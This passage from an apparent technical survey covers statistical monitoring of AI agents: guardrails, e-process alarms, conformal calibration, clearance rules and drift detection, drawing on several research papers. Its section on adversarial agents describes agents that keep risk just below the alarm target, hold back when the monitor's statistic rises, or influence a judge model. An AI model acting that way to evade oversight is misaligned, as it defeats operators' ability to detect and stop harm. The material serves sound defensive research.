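A guardrail can also gain time by predicting what an action will do. *DreamGuard* uses a small neural network that summarises the run so far, takes the agent's proposed action and predicts a summary of the state that would follow. It uses this prediction to compute two scores, one for immediate danger and one for risk that is building up. To train the second score, the researchers label the steps before a hazard as partly risky, with higher values closer to the hazard. DreamGuard delays each action by 25 milliseconds on average.

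The guardrail blocks an action if the immediate score is too high, and holds it if a combination of both scores is too high. Each threshold comes from the sorted maximum scores from safe runs, as in split conformal calibration, except that if there are too few safe runs for the chosen level, the method uses the highest maximum instead of leaving the threshold unset. With 9 safe runs, for example, the false-alarm probability could then be 10% even if the operator asked for 5%.

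On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk accumulates over several steps, the guardrail intervened in 96.3% of hazardous runs and 3.7% of safe ones. Every successful intervention came before the first hazardous action, by 3.6 steps on average. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 safe runs. If so, 3.7% is a single false alert, and the true rate could be as high as 19%.

The researchers kept the same thresholds for three other benchmarks, where most hazards are more immediate.

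| Benchmark | Hazardous runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The higher false-alert rates don't contradict the calibration, which only covers runs like those in SafetyDrift. The detection figures count interventions at any point in a run, including those too late to prevent harm. On ASSE-Security, the guardrail intervened before the first hazardous action in 34.8% of hazardous runs. Intervening at that action would also have prevented the harm, so the guardrail acted in time in somewhere between 35% and 77% of these runs.

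Predicting an action's result seems to help mostly by reducing false alerts. Without it, the guardrail flagged 25.4% of safe runs on ASSE-Security instead of 9.8%, while detection barely changed.

### The test that would settle the choice of threshold

A direct test would apply Ville's line and a calibrated threshold to the same running statistic, such as E-valuator's estimated ratio, on the same set of long agent runs. It would report false alarms, failures caught and delay for both thresholds at false-alarm levels of 5% and 1%. Each existing comparison lacks part of this. E-valuator's tests used runs of a few steps and mostly high false-alarm levels. Schirmer and colleagues included the 5% level, but tested maths solutions and chats instead of agent runs. Kumar and colleagues used runs of up to 100 steps, but compared two different statistics and reported the martingale's results at 10%.

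Suitable data already exist. The TerminalBench collection used for *PrefixGuard* averages 37 steps per run and has 1,111 successful calibration runs and 1,122 successful test runs, enough to measure a 5% false-alarm rate to within about 1.3 percentage points.

At a 5% false-alarm level, the calibrated threshold should work better than Ville's line, because it needs only 59 successful runs with δ₂ = 5% and leaves less of the false-alarm allowance unused. Ville's line could be better at lower levels, because it needs no successful runs beyond those used to estimate the ratio, while the calibrated threshold needs 299 at 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. But at 0.1%, Ville's line raises an alarm only when the ratio reaches 1,000, and the estimate is least reliable at such extremes because few successful runs come near them. If the estimated ratio kept false alarms within 1% on long runs, Ville's line would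 be the better choice for operators with few successful runs. Otherwise, they would have to collect more runs or accept a higher false-alarm level.

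## Requiring evidence of safety before the agent goes on

The alarms described so far let an agent continue unless there is strong evidence against it. Their guarantee limits how many good runs they stop, but not how many bad runs they miss. In Kumar and colleagues' test on desktop tasks, an alarm that could stop at most 5% of successful runs missed 72% of the failed ones. If an agent can delete files or send money, a missed failure may do far more harm than an unnecessary stop, so false alarms are arguably the wrong error to control.

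The alternative is to take "the agent is unsafe" as the null hypothesis and let the agent act or release an answer only once the evidence rejects that hypothesis. The level δ is then the highest allowed probability of ever clearing an unsafe agent. The biggest practical difference is that an alarm lets a run continue when there is little evidence either way, while a clearance rule holds it back.

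### Reversing the bet

With R_s again as the loss on step s and α as the target risk, the new null hypothesis is

E[R_s | H_{s−1}] ≥ α for every step s.

The gambler now bets on clean steps, which changes the sign of the bet:

M_t = ∏_{s=1}^{t} (1 − λ_s(R_s − α)), with 0 ≤ λ_s ≤ 1/(1 − α).

The upper limit on λ_s keeps the factor from going negative when a step fails completely. If the agent is unsafe, each factor averages at most 1, so Ville's inequality applies as before. The operator clears the agent to continue when M_t reaches 1/δ.

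With α = 0.08, a clean step can multiply M_t by at most 1/0.92, or about 1.087. With δ = 0.05, M_t must reach 20 for the agent to be cleared. It can reach at most 18.5 after 35 clean steps and 20.1 after 36, so clearance takes at least 36 clean steps in a row. The alarm can fire after only two failed steps.

No other rule based on the same losses can clear the agent sooner. An agent with an independent 8% chance of failing each step has a 5.4% chance of starting with 35 clean steps, so a rule that cleared agents at that point would exceed the 5% limit. Clean steps are weak evidence because even an agent at the limit of acceptable risk has a 92% chance of completing each step cleanly.

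The figure of 36 is also based on the largest possible bet, which loses everything on the first failure, so a gambler who expects some failures has to bet less. The table shows the approximate average time to clearance with the best constant bet.

| Share of steps that fail | Steps to clearance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36 |
| 1% | 58 |
| 2% | 88 |
| 4% | 228 |

In the 2% row, one failure cuts M_t to a quarter of its value, and the agent needs 22 clean steps to make up for it. An agent with no failures needs more steps when the operator tolerates less risk: 299 at α = 1% and 2,995 at α = 0.1%.

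Clearance also shows only that the risk was below α on at least some earlier steps. It is evidence about the next step only if the risk has not risen. For example, an agent could be cleared after 36 harmless web searches and then delete a database.

In practice, too, an agent can't build up a record of safe actions if it isn't allowed to act. The methods below instead use drafts, withheld answers or past runs as evidence.

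### Releasing an answer

*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies workflows in which a language model proposes an answer, a verifier scores it, and the model tries again. Each candidate answer is one step, so the evidence builds up within a single task. The candidate answers do no harm while the system withholds them. The null hypothesis is that the workflow can't solve the task.

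To turn a score into evidence, Cho and Sun compare it with a pool of n wrong answers that the verifier had scored highly. If S_t is the score of the current candidate, then

p_t = (1 + number of pool scores ≥ S_t) / (n + 1).

A small p_t means that few wrong answers have scored this well. The gambler bets that p_t will be small, as in Kumar and colleagues' conformal martingale. The system releases the current candidate when M_t reaches 1/δ.

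Cho and Sun tested the rule on Python problems from the MBPP+ benchmark, with up to ten programs per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model. The verifier score was the share of 30 visible tests that a program passed, and 70 hidden tests determined whether it was correct. Of the 170 wrong programs in the pool, 24 had passed all the visible tests, so even a perfect score gives p_t = 25/171, or 0.146, and multiplies M_t by only 1.56. Releasing a program at δ = 5% takes seven perfect scores in a row. At 1% it would take eleven, so the system could not release anything within ten attempts.

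In the table, a task counts as solvable if at least one of its ten programs was correct.

| Release rule | Released on 30 unsolvable tasks | Released on 148 solvable tasks | Average attempt at release, solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process, δ = 5% | 0% | 74% | 7.2 |
| E-process, δ = 10% | 0% | 77% | 6.3 |
| Verifier score high and stable | 23% | 93% | 2.5 |
| Model's uncertainty low | 77% | 78% | 2.0 |

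With only 30 unsolvable tasks, the true rate of false release could be almost 10%. The bound also doesn't cover releasing a wrong program on a solvable task, although this happened in only one of 110 releases at δ = 5%. The method needs a detailed verifier. With 10 visible tests instead of 30, it released nothing at either level.

The proof assumes that on an unsolvable task, the next score is no more likely to be high than a score drawn from the pool, whatever has happened so far. A model that keeps repeating the same mistake violates this assumption. On one task, all ten programs were wrong, and each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. Only about 21% of the pool had scored that well, so every repetition counted as new evidence and M_t rose to 5.5. At δ = 10%, where the threshold is 10, the system correctly released nothing, but four more such programs would have pushed M_t over it. At δ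 = 20%, the threshold is 5, and M_t crosses it on the tenth attempt. This appears to be the one false release that Cho and Sun report at that level.

### Clearing a threshold over many answers

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, accumulate evidence over a stream of tasks. In their example, a hospital runs its own medical question-answering model under a contract that lets at most 5% of released answers fail an automatic check. Each step is one answered question. The system releases an answer if the answer's uncertainty score is below a threshold, and the test is meant to find which thresholds are safe.

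Each of 15 candidate thresholds has its own running statistic. If an answer's score falls below a threshold, that threshold's statistic is multiplied by the reversed factor 1 − λ(R − α), where R is 1 if the answer fails the check and 0 if it passes. If the score doesn't fall below the threshold, the statistic stays the same. The system uses the most permissive threshold whose statistic has reached its line, and releases nothing until there is one. The check also covers withheld answers, so the evidence can grow before the first release. An operator can check a withheld answer, but often can't find out what a withheld action would have done.

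Testing 15 thresholds at once raises the line that the evidence must reach for each one. With δ = 5%, the basic version of the method sets that line at 600 instead of 20. At α = 8%, reaching it would then take 77 correct answers in a row with the largest possible bet. It would take about 850 with the much more cautious betting rule that Khosravi and Huo use, but they shorten the wait by starting with data from before deployment.

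At every point in the stream, the theorem bounds the failure rate among released answers by α plus a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. It requires that a threshold, once safe, stays safe or changes only within known limits. Another version, for less stable conditions, discards its evidence at set times and starts again. Each restart takes roughly 100 to 400 questions.

In the reported tests on eight benchmarks, the failure rate among released answers never exceeded the limit, and the system released between 29% and 72% of answers. On the medical questions of MedQA, where the model failed 31.5% of the time, the limit was 20%, four times what the hospital's contract allows. The system released 39% of answers, and 11% of those were wrong. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, with a limit of 5%, it released 72% of answers, and 2.6% of those were wrong.

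When Khosravi and Huo reordered the questions to imitate changing conditions, the method released nothing in nine of the sixteen cases, although according to the abstract it released something in every test condition.

### Clearing tool calls for direct execution

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for deciding which of an agent's proposed tool calls may run without a further check. For each call, the system multiplies the estimated probability of failure by the estimated severity of the consequences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Calls with a product below a threshold may run directly. The rest go to a verifier, a sandbox or a human.

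The operator chooses the threshold from a fixed list of K candidates, using recorded calls from past runs. A candidate passes if

average loss + √(log(K/δ) / (2n)) ≤ α,

where n is the number of recorded calls that would have run directly under that threshold, and the loss is the severity of a call that failed and 0 for one that didn't. The burden of proof is again on safety, but this is a fixed-sample test instead of an e-process. The operator can't keep adding runs and repeating the test until a threshold passes. A step is a single tool call, and each past run contributes only one, because calls within a run depend on each other.

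All the evidence comes from simulation. With 40,000 past runs, 20 candidate thresholds and δ = 10%, the rule could certify a restricted policy at α = 0.014. This policy ran 62% of calls directly, with a true average loss of 0.0035. At stricter limits the rule certified nothing, because the square-root margin alone was about 0.010. That margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is very loose for losses this small. A well-chosen reversed bet would clear the same policy after about 930 directly executed calls on average, while this test used about 25,000.

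A low average loss per call can also hide considerable harm per run. At α = 0.015, the rule certified the system with no threshold, although 7% of that system's 20-call runs contained at least one serious failure. Some of these failures came from calls that had already been checked. Zhang and colleagues describe CASEL as a way to allocate scrutiny, not as a safety guarantee.

### Stopping a chain of thought

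Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and they often continue after the answer has stopped changing. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) use two running statistics to decide when to stop. After each step, which is one passage of reasoning between blank lines, the system prompts the model for its current answer and counts how many steps in a row have led to the same one.

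The method stops on apparent success as well as on apparent failure. One statistic accumulates evidence that this stability signal is above its own slow-moving average, and when it crosses its threshold, the system returns the current answer. The other accumulates evidence that the signal is falling, and when it crosses its threshold, the system hands the problem to a fallback.

The null hypothesis for the first statistic is that the signal does not tend to exceed its average, and for the second, that the signal is no more likely to fall than to rise. Neither is about whether the answer is correct. The signal rises when the model settles on an answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, so the test can correctly reject its null hypothesis and still return a wrong answer.

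This happened often in tests with three models on four sets of maths problems. Of the problems that the models would have solved with full reasoning, the method stopped early with a wrong answer on 36% at a nominal level of 10%, and on 19% at a level of 1%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the signal. The method therefore gives no assurance that an answer is safe to act on, but it is still useful for saving computation. With at most half the tokens, its best version got 57% of the problems right without any calibration, compared with about 55% for the best rule calibrated on 50 past problems and 73% for full reasoning.

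### Which actions can wait for proof

The main objection to requiring evidence of safety is that the system would defer almost everything on short runs. The question-answering agents in the HotpotQA experiments averaged 4.7 steps, but at α = 8% and δ = 5%, no run shorter than 36 steps can be cleared, however well it goes. To clear a flawless five-step run, the operator would have to accept a target risk of about 45%.

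Collecting evidence across runs makes the requirement more realistic. An agent that completes 299 supervised database migrations without a failure could earn clearance for that kind of migration at α = 1%. The clearance lasts only while the agent, its tools and the tasks stay much the same. It doesn't identify the individual run in which something goes wrong, so a cleared agent still needs an alarm.

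Until then, a human has to approve each action. That burden is reasonable when the action is rare, irreversible and potentially very damaging, such as deleting production data, transferring a large sum or publishing a software package. An ordinary alarm is enough for a web search or an edit to a draft, because the agent can usually retry or undo a mistake.

CASEL's simulation gives a rough idea of how many approvals such a policy might need. Of the simulated calls, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. The system asked for human approval only for irreversible calls with serious estimated consequences, which were 8.7% of all calls, or fewer than two per 20-call run on average. Serious failures occurred in 7.0% of runs, compared with 14.8% when the system used the same amount of computation but chose calls for scrutiny by their probability of failure alone. These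 figures assume that human approval removes 96% of errors, which real reviewers may not achieve.

Deferral also makes sense only when waiting is safe. An agent responding to a cyberattack or a failing power supply may do more harm by waiting for approval than by making a mistake. The operator of such an agent needs evidence of safety from simulations or supervised exercises before the emergency begins.

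## What breaks the false-alarm guarantee

Ville's inequality assumes that the running statistic doesn't grow on average while a run is acceptable. Errors in an estimated density ratio can break this assumption, as they did in E-valuator's long chess games. An unlucky calibration set, a new version of the model or a restart halfway through a run can break it too. Sometimes the assumption holds but the operator needs more than the bound provides, such as few false alarms over a month of runs, or a limit on the damage from an agent that works around the monitor.

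### Calibration that is right only on average

The flag game assumed that 5% of steps in acceptable runs get a flag. An operator would usually have to estimate this rate from calibration runs. Suppose the estimate is 5% but the true rate is 7%. The average multiplier on an acceptable run is then

0.07 × 6 + 0.93 × 0.737 = 1.105,

so the gambler's money grows by about 10% per step on average, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. It doesn't help that the method of estimation is right on average. The operator draws one calibration set and uses it for every later step, so the error never averages out.

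*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) addresses this problem with Anytime-FC-RAG, a monitoring protocol for a question-answering service that searches several private document collections and returns a set of possible answers. A miss occurs when the set leaves out the correct answer. The service sets its threshold for including an answer by split conformal calibration on labeled questions, so the miss rate stays below the target only on average over calibration sets.

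With a target miss rate of 10% and 100 calibration questions, the true miss rate depends on which questions the operator drew. It follows a Beta(10, 91) distribution with a mean of 9.9%, but it exceeds 10% for 45% of calibration sets and 13% for about one in seven. If the true rate is 13% and the gambler bets that misses exceed 10%, the best constant bet adds 0.0046 to log M_t per question. An alarm that sounds when M_t reaches 20 would then go off after about 650 questions, even if nothing had changed since calibration.

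The repair is to bet against a higher rate, which Dubey and Huo call the allowance. They set it so that the true miss rate exceeds it for only a small share of calibration sets. With 100 questions and a share of 1.25%, the allowance is 17.5%. The operator then has two error budgets. One, δ_cal, is the chance that the allowance is too low, and the other, δ_e, is the chance of a false alarm if it is not. Together they give

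P(M_t ≥ 1/δ_e at some step t) ≤ δ_e + δ_cal.

The proof uses a second, imaginary gambler who makes the same bets as the real one but loses everything if the allowance is too low. This gambler's money is a supermartingale even if the calibration set was unlucky, so it reaches 1/δ_e with probability at most δ_e. The real gambler's money differs from it only when the allowance is too low, which has probability at most δ_cal. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most δ_e + δ_cal. To keep this sum at 5%, the operator could set δ_e and δ_cal to 2.5% each, which puts the alarm threshold at 1/0.025 = 40.

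The repair makes the alarm less sensitive. With 100 calibration questions, the service's miss rate could rise from 10% to 17% without giving the gambler any advantage. With 1,000 questions, it could rise only to about 12%.

The conformal p-values that Kumar et al. and Cho and Sun bet on carry the same risk, because they compare every new score with one fixed set of old scores. If that set contains unusually few high scores, every later p-value tends to be too small.

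Reusing data can also break the bound. An operator who tries several models on the calibration questions and keeps the one with the fewest misses has partly selected for luck, so the operator can't use the same questions to certify that model. The operator must either choose the model first and then draw new questions for it, or divide δ_cal among all the candidates. The operator must also fix the allowance before seeing the outcome, as with the target for a single step. In one of Dubey and Huo's simulations, setting the allowance afterwards led to false alarms in 15% of cases, against a limit of 5%.

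### When the model, the tools or the users change

A threshold set from completed runs is valid only while new runs resemble the old ones. According to Xie, new runs may differ in a deployed system because users adapt to earlier responses, retrieval sources change, tools create feedback loops, or developers update the model. Even if a website only adds a confirmation page to every purchase, sound runs become longer, and an alarm that treats length as a warning sign will stop more of them. ToolChain-CRC reweights calibration runs, but this helps only if some of them resemble the new conditions.

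When the operator knows about a change, they can recalibrate the threshold. Dubey and Huo tested this by replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. With a threshold calibrated on the old model's scores, the new model missed 15.4% of answers, against a target of 10%. Recalibrating on fresh questions reduced this to 8.9%.

Every recalibration is another chance to draw an unlucky set, however. With 100 independent calibrations, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.4%. The operator therefore has to divide δ_cal among them. If the number of calibrations is unknown, the r-th can receive

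6δ_cal / (π² r²),

because these shares add up to δ_cal however many there are. Calibrations that the operator discards also count, since otherwise one could keep drawing questions until the result looked good.

Operators don't always know that something has changed, for instance when a supplier updates a model without notice. To detect such changes, they can run an alarm over the whole deployment, counting each finished run or answered question as one step.

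*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the linear bet against a target risk α. The false-alarm bound holds under any change that keeps the risk below α. As in a single run, the monitor needs no calibration set, but it needs an audited label for every step it bets on.

Tests of the betting monitors used an image classifier that had to recognise a growing share of outliers, satellite images from several years, and a naval gas turbine as it wore out. The target risk and the false-alarm level were both 10%. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm when the average loss so far exceeded 10%, followed the true risk closely but gave too many false alarms. The betting monitors kept false alarms within the 10% limit but took longer to react.

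Alarms take longest to sound when the trouble starts late. Timans and colleagues set each bet from past losses, and bet nothing while the average past loss is below α. Suppose α is 10%, and 5% of the first 1,000 answers fail, then 30% of later ones. The average takes another 250 answers to pass 10%, and until then the gambler hardly bets. If the gambler averages only the latest 50 answers, the average passes 10% after about 10 answers. Using such a window to choose the bet size keeps the false-alarm bound intact, but dropping old losses from M_t itself would break it.

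### Detecting any change at all

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which is designed for models that predict probabilities. It tests whether the match between predictions and outcomes has changed, and it has no target risk. For each prediction, it records where the outcome fell within the predicted distribution, as a number between 0 and 1, and ranks that number among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, whatever the previous ranks were, so the gambler can bet that the ranks will cluster. The comparison set grows with the stream, so PITMonitor doesn't rely on a separate calibration set, which could be unrepresentative by chance.

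Since nobody knows when a change will happen, PITMonitor divides the starting money among gamblers who begin at different steps. The gambler who begins at step τ gets 1/(τ(τ+1)) of a unit. These shares add up to 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability of ever raising a false alarm is still at most δ. But late starters get very little. The gambler who begins at step 2,501 has to multiply their share by about 125 million to reach an alarm threshold of 20, which takes about six times as much evidence, on the log scale, as starting with a full unit.

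Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams in which a change came after 2,500 observations. With the false-alarm limit set at 5%, it raised false alarms in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that spread slowly through the data. ADWIN, an older detector, did better on every measure, with false alarms in 0.9% of streams and delays of 27, 27 and 115 observations. But its false alarms can accumulate in longer streams, because its bound applies only to a single window of data, not to the monitor's whole lifetime. Four other detectors, run with their default settings, raised false alarms in about 90% of streams or more.

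Some monitors can raise alarms for harmless changes. PITMonitor, for example, can raise one when a model's predictions improve. Dubey and Huo changed the scores in simulated streams without changing any misses. A martingale that tests whether the scores are exchangeable raised alarms in 14% to 97% of these streams, depending on the change, while their own monitor, which bets only on misses, did so in 0.3%. Both results are correct because the monitors test different null hypotheses. An operator needs the exchangeability test to check whether the calibration runs are still representative, and the miss-based monitor to stop only harmful systems.

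### CUSUM, e-detectors and average run length

PITMonitor pays for its lifetime bound by giving late gamblers almost no money. Another option is to give every new gambler a full unit. The CUSUM e-detector does this and reports the largest sum that any of them holds. If S_t is the payoff at step t, it equals

M_t = max(1, M_{t−1}) · S_t.

In effect, whenever the money falls below 1, the operator tops it up. Kumar and colleagues' CUSUM does the same on a log scale by never letting its total fall below 0. The Shiryaev–Roberts version instead adds up the money of all the gamblers:

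M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) · S_t.

The top-ups make the alarm much faster after a long clean period. In the flag game, if 5% of steps get flags, log M_t falls by about 0.2 per step, so after 100 acceptable steps it is near −20. If the run then turns bad, M_t takes about 70 steps to reach 20, while a CUSUM, which gets the top-ups, takes about nine.

But Ville's inequality doesn't apply to a gambler who keeps receiving new money. By step t, the gamblers have received t units between them, so on an acceptable stream their expected total is at most t. Statisticians call a nonnegative process an e-detector if, for every stopping time τ, it satisfies

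E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

when nothing has changed. If the alarm sounds when M_t reaches a line at c, then M_τ is at least c at that moment, so E[τ] must be at least c as well. E[τ] is the average run length, the average number of steps before the first false alarm. With the line at 20, it is at least 20 steps. In the flag game, the true figure for the CUSUM is about 190.

A guarantee on the average run length is much weaker than a guarantee that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. An alarm with an average run length of 190 steps will almost certainly go off eventually on an acceptable stream. The average can also be high even when many false alarms come early. For example, an alarm that goes off at the first step on half of all acceptable streams, and never on the rest, has an infinite average run length.

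An e-detector can still give an ordinary false-alarm bound for a run with a step limit. If the run stops at the alarm or after N steps, whichever comes first, the e-detector's expected value at that point is at most N. By Markov's inequality, the chance of a false alarm within N steps is therefore at most N/c, where c is the alarm threshold. Limiting that chance to 5% over 20 steps requires a threshold of 400, instead of the 20 that would be enough for an e-process.

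Average run length suits a service that runs for years, where the operator expects an occasional false alarm and resets the monitor. It suits a single agent run less well, because one false alarm can destroy an hour of work. A calibrated threshold can restore the stricter bound, but only up to the length used for calibration. Dubey and Huo calibrated CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts alarms to a 5% false-alarm limit over 5,000 questions, then ran them for 20,000. Their false-alarm rate rose to between 19% and 27%, while the rate for Dubey and Huo's own monitor, which uses Ville's line, stayed at 3.6%. The calibrated alarms were better at detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 12.3%, catching it in more than 90% of streams, compared with 60% for Ville's line. However, they had an advantage because Dubey and Huo gave them the new miss rate in advance.

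*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies the Shiryaev–Roberts version to text and images. Nobody can list in advance all the ways such data might change, so the gambler learns what to bet on. At each step, the gambler estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to tell items before that point from items after it. The payoff depends on the classifier's score for the next item minus its average score on a calibration set. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions for the classifier to use, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere.

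They tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco before and after a known model update. The learning monitors generally detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed definition of change, and on the clinical notes all of them did. The questions also helped explain the alarm. After the update, clinicians less often had to restructure the drafts or remove irrelevant content, so the change detected here also seems to be an improvement.

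Zhou and colleagues used only 30 calibration items, few enough that an unlucky set can cause false alarms. If 52% of reviews mention the atmosphere, the share in a sample of 30 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With a sample share of 43%, such reviews would seem to have become more common even if the stream hadn't changed, and the gambler would profit. The theorem guarantees the average run length only in the limit of a large calibration set. In the experiments, the average run length was consistent with the target or above it, but this is also an average over calibration sets. An operator has only one set, and if it is unlucky, false alarms can come quickly even though long runs with lucky sets keep the average high.

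### Many runs and several monitors

Even when every assumption holds, δ limits the chance of a false alarm only within a single run. With δ = 5%, 1,000 acceptable runs could produce up to 50 false alarms on average. The flag alarm, whose false-alarm rate is below 5%, would average 21. False alarms may also cluster when runs share a problem, such as a slow website, so a week with few false alarms doesn't show that the next week will have few.

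To keep the chance of *any* false alarm in 1,000 runs at 5%, each run's level must be 0.005%, which puts Ville's line at 20,000. Because evidence multiplies, the flag alarm would still take only about 31 steps to stop a bad run, instead of nine. A calibrated threshold at the same level, with a 5% chance of an unlucky sample, would require about 60,000 successful calibration runs.

False alarms also add up when several monitors watch the same run. An operator might use one for tool errors, one for attempts to leave the permitted workspace, one for repeated actions and one for harmful text. If each can stop the run and has a false-alarm level of 5%, the chance of a false alarm during the run can reach 20%. Dividing each monitor's level by four restores the overall 5% bound and raises its alarm threshold from 20 to 80.

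When the monitors are e-processes, averaging them is better. If M¹ to M⁴ each have an expected value of at most 1 at every stopping time, then so does

(M¹ + M² + M³ + M⁴) / 4,

and the operator can stop the run when this average reaches 20. The average reaches 20 whenever a single monitor reaches 80, so it is never slower than four separate alarms with divided levels. It can also be faster. Values of 36, 30, 10 and 4 average 20, although no monitor is close to 80. An operator who trusts one monitor more can give it a larger weight, as long as the weights add up to 1.

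The same reasoning justifies splitting money between bet sizes, PITMonitor's division between starting times, and the averaged detectors that Zhou and colleagues tested. It holds however the monitors are related, as long as each remains an e-process given the monitors' combined information. Otherwise, one monitor's information could reveal the result of another's bet in advance.

Multiplying the monitors' values together is generally not valid. With two copies of the flag alarm, one flag would multiply the combined value by 36, and the average multiplier on an acceptable run would be 2.3. The operator also can't compare the highest monitor value with the ordinary alarm threshold. Alarms based on learned scores need a different fix because their statistics aren't e-processes. For these alarms, the operator can combine the scores first and then calibrate one threshold on the highest combined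 score in each successful run.

Correcting for the number of monitors doesn't help if their model of normal behavior is wrong. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, monitored several internal measurements of a small language model during further training, using CUSUM alarms and a correction for their number. The alarms were calibrated on two healthy training runs but still went off on a third healthy run. The measurements drift even in healthy training, and two runs were too few to show how much. Wang notes that e-processes would also have needed an accurate description of a healthy run.

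### Restarting after an intervention

Suppose an alarm correctly stops an agent, and a human fixes the mistake and resumes the run. M_t is still above the line, so it can't trigger a new alarm. To monitor the rest of the run, the operator has to reset M_t to 1, which adds a new 5% chance of stopping sound work. A run with nine such corrections has ten stretches in which a false alarm could occur, so the total risk can approach 50%.

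The risk is smaller if the run was acceptable all along and the human dismisses the alarm. The chance of a first false alarm is at most 5%, and the operator restarts only if one happens, so the chance of a second is at most 5% of 5%, or 0.25%.

Resetting M_t when no alarm has fired is more dangerous. An operator might do this whenever the user sends a new message, so that old evidence doesn't affect a new request. Each reset gives the run another 5% chance of a false alarm, so false alarms accumulate as they do with a simple threshold at each step.

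Dubey and Huo allow restarts if the false-alarm levels of all the stretches add up to no more than a fixed total. For example, with a total of 5%, the first stretch could have a level of 2.5%, the second 1.25% and the third 0.625%, with lines at 40, 80 and 160. If the level keeps halving, the sum stays below 5% however many restarts there are. The later lines are higher, so the alarm becomes slower after the agent has already gone wrong several times. An operator who wants to catch repeated mistakes quickly can accept a higher total instead, which may be reasonable after several confirmed mistakes.

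If there has been no alarm, M_t can continue without weakening the false-alarm guarantee. Dubey and Huo do this by default when a service changes its model, provided the new allowance is ready before the next question. This keeps the evidence against earlier versions, but also the losses from a long good period, which delay an alarm if the new model is faulty.

### Agents that stay just below the line

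An adversary can cause harm without breaking the false-alarm bound. The bound limits how often the alarm stops acceptable runs, and a run whose risk is always slightly below α is acceptable by definition. An attacker who controls the agent, or an agent that has learned which behaviour triggers the alarm, may keep the risk at that level. A better test can't fix this, because the problem is the choice of α. This is another reason to give severe harm its own, much lower target.

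A more difficult case is an agent that exceeds α but holds back whenever M_t gets high. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, derives a limit on how much harm it can do before the alarm stops it. The agent may carry out at most N tasks, each of which either contains a violation or doesn't. M_t is the average of N likelihood ratios, each built for a different violation rate above α. When M_t reaches 1/δ, the operator stops the agent permanently. For N of at least 8, the number of violations up to that point exceeds α times the number of tasks by at most

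√( (N/2) · [log(N/δ) + (1 − α)/(4α)] ) + 1.

This holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, even if the adversary knows the rule and sees M_t after each task. Until there is an alarm, the N gamblers together hold less than N/δ, so each of them holds less than N/δ. A large excess of violations would have pushed the gambler whose guess was closest to the actual rate past that limit.

With α = 10% and δ = 5%, the excess is at most about 23 violations in 100 tasks and 270 in 10,000. As a share of tasks, the limit falls from 23% to 2.7%, so it is of little use for short deployments but fairly strict for long ones. A monitor with a single fixed bet has no such limit, and its excess can keep growing in proportion to the number of steps if the failure rate is above α but too low for the bet to profit.

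Singh also tested the monitors in a sandbox, on deployments of 24 tasks against an adversary that knew the rule and could see M_t.

| Monitor | Violations per deployment |
|---|---|
| None | 12.00 |
| Single fixed bet | 4.71 |
| Average of many bets | 3.81 |

The averaged monitor stopped 45 of the 48 deployments, which cut the mean number of tasks carried out from 24 to 12.2. Much of the reduction in violations therefore came from ending the work early. The violation rate per task carried out fell from 50% to about 31%. Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 deployments without an attack, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%.

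The limit holds only if the adversary can't alter the outcome records. If the monitor relies on a judge model whose scores the agent can influence, M_t no longer measures violations. The stop must also be permanent, since every restart would allow a new excess. The excess counts only violations above the rate α. If an agent would normally cause violations in 2% of tasks and α is 10%, an adversary can add 8 violations per 100 tasks without using up any of the allowed excess. The formula also weights all violations equally, so deleting a database counts as much as a minor rule violation.

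## What stopping early saves and what it costs

With a valid bound on false alarms, the operator knows how many good runs an alarm may stop. Whether the alarm is worth using also depends on how common bad runs are, how many of them it catches in time, and what happens after it sounds.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an alarm stops 60% of bad runs and 5% of good ones. If 100 of 1,000 runs are bad, it stops 60 bad runs and 45 good ones, so 60 of its 105 alarms are right. If only 10 are bad, it stops 6 bad runs and about 50 good ones, so only 6 of its roughly 56 alarms are right.

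In general, if a share p of runs is bad and the alarm uses its full false-alarm allowance δ, the share of alarms that are right is

p · power / (p · power + (1 − p) · δ).

Let B be the average harm that a true alarm avoids, and L the average value that a false alarm destroys. The alarm pays for itself when p · power · B is larger than (1 − p) · δ · L, or

B / L > (1 − p) · δ / (p · power).

The right-hand side is the number of false alarms per true alarm. It is 45/60 = 0.75 when 10% of runs are bad and 49.5/6, or about 8, when 1% are bad. If one run in 1,000 is bad, a true alarm has to avoid about 83 times as much harm as a false alarm causes.

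When an alarm stops a run that is heading for a wrong answer, it saves only the steps the agent would still have taken, while a false alarm can stop a run that would have solved its task. B is then often smaller than L, so the alarm is worth having only if failures are common. If bad runs delete production databases, B may be thousands of times L, and even an alarm that is usually wrong can be worth having. B counts only the harm that the alarm prevents, so if half of the true alarms come after the deletion, B falls by half.

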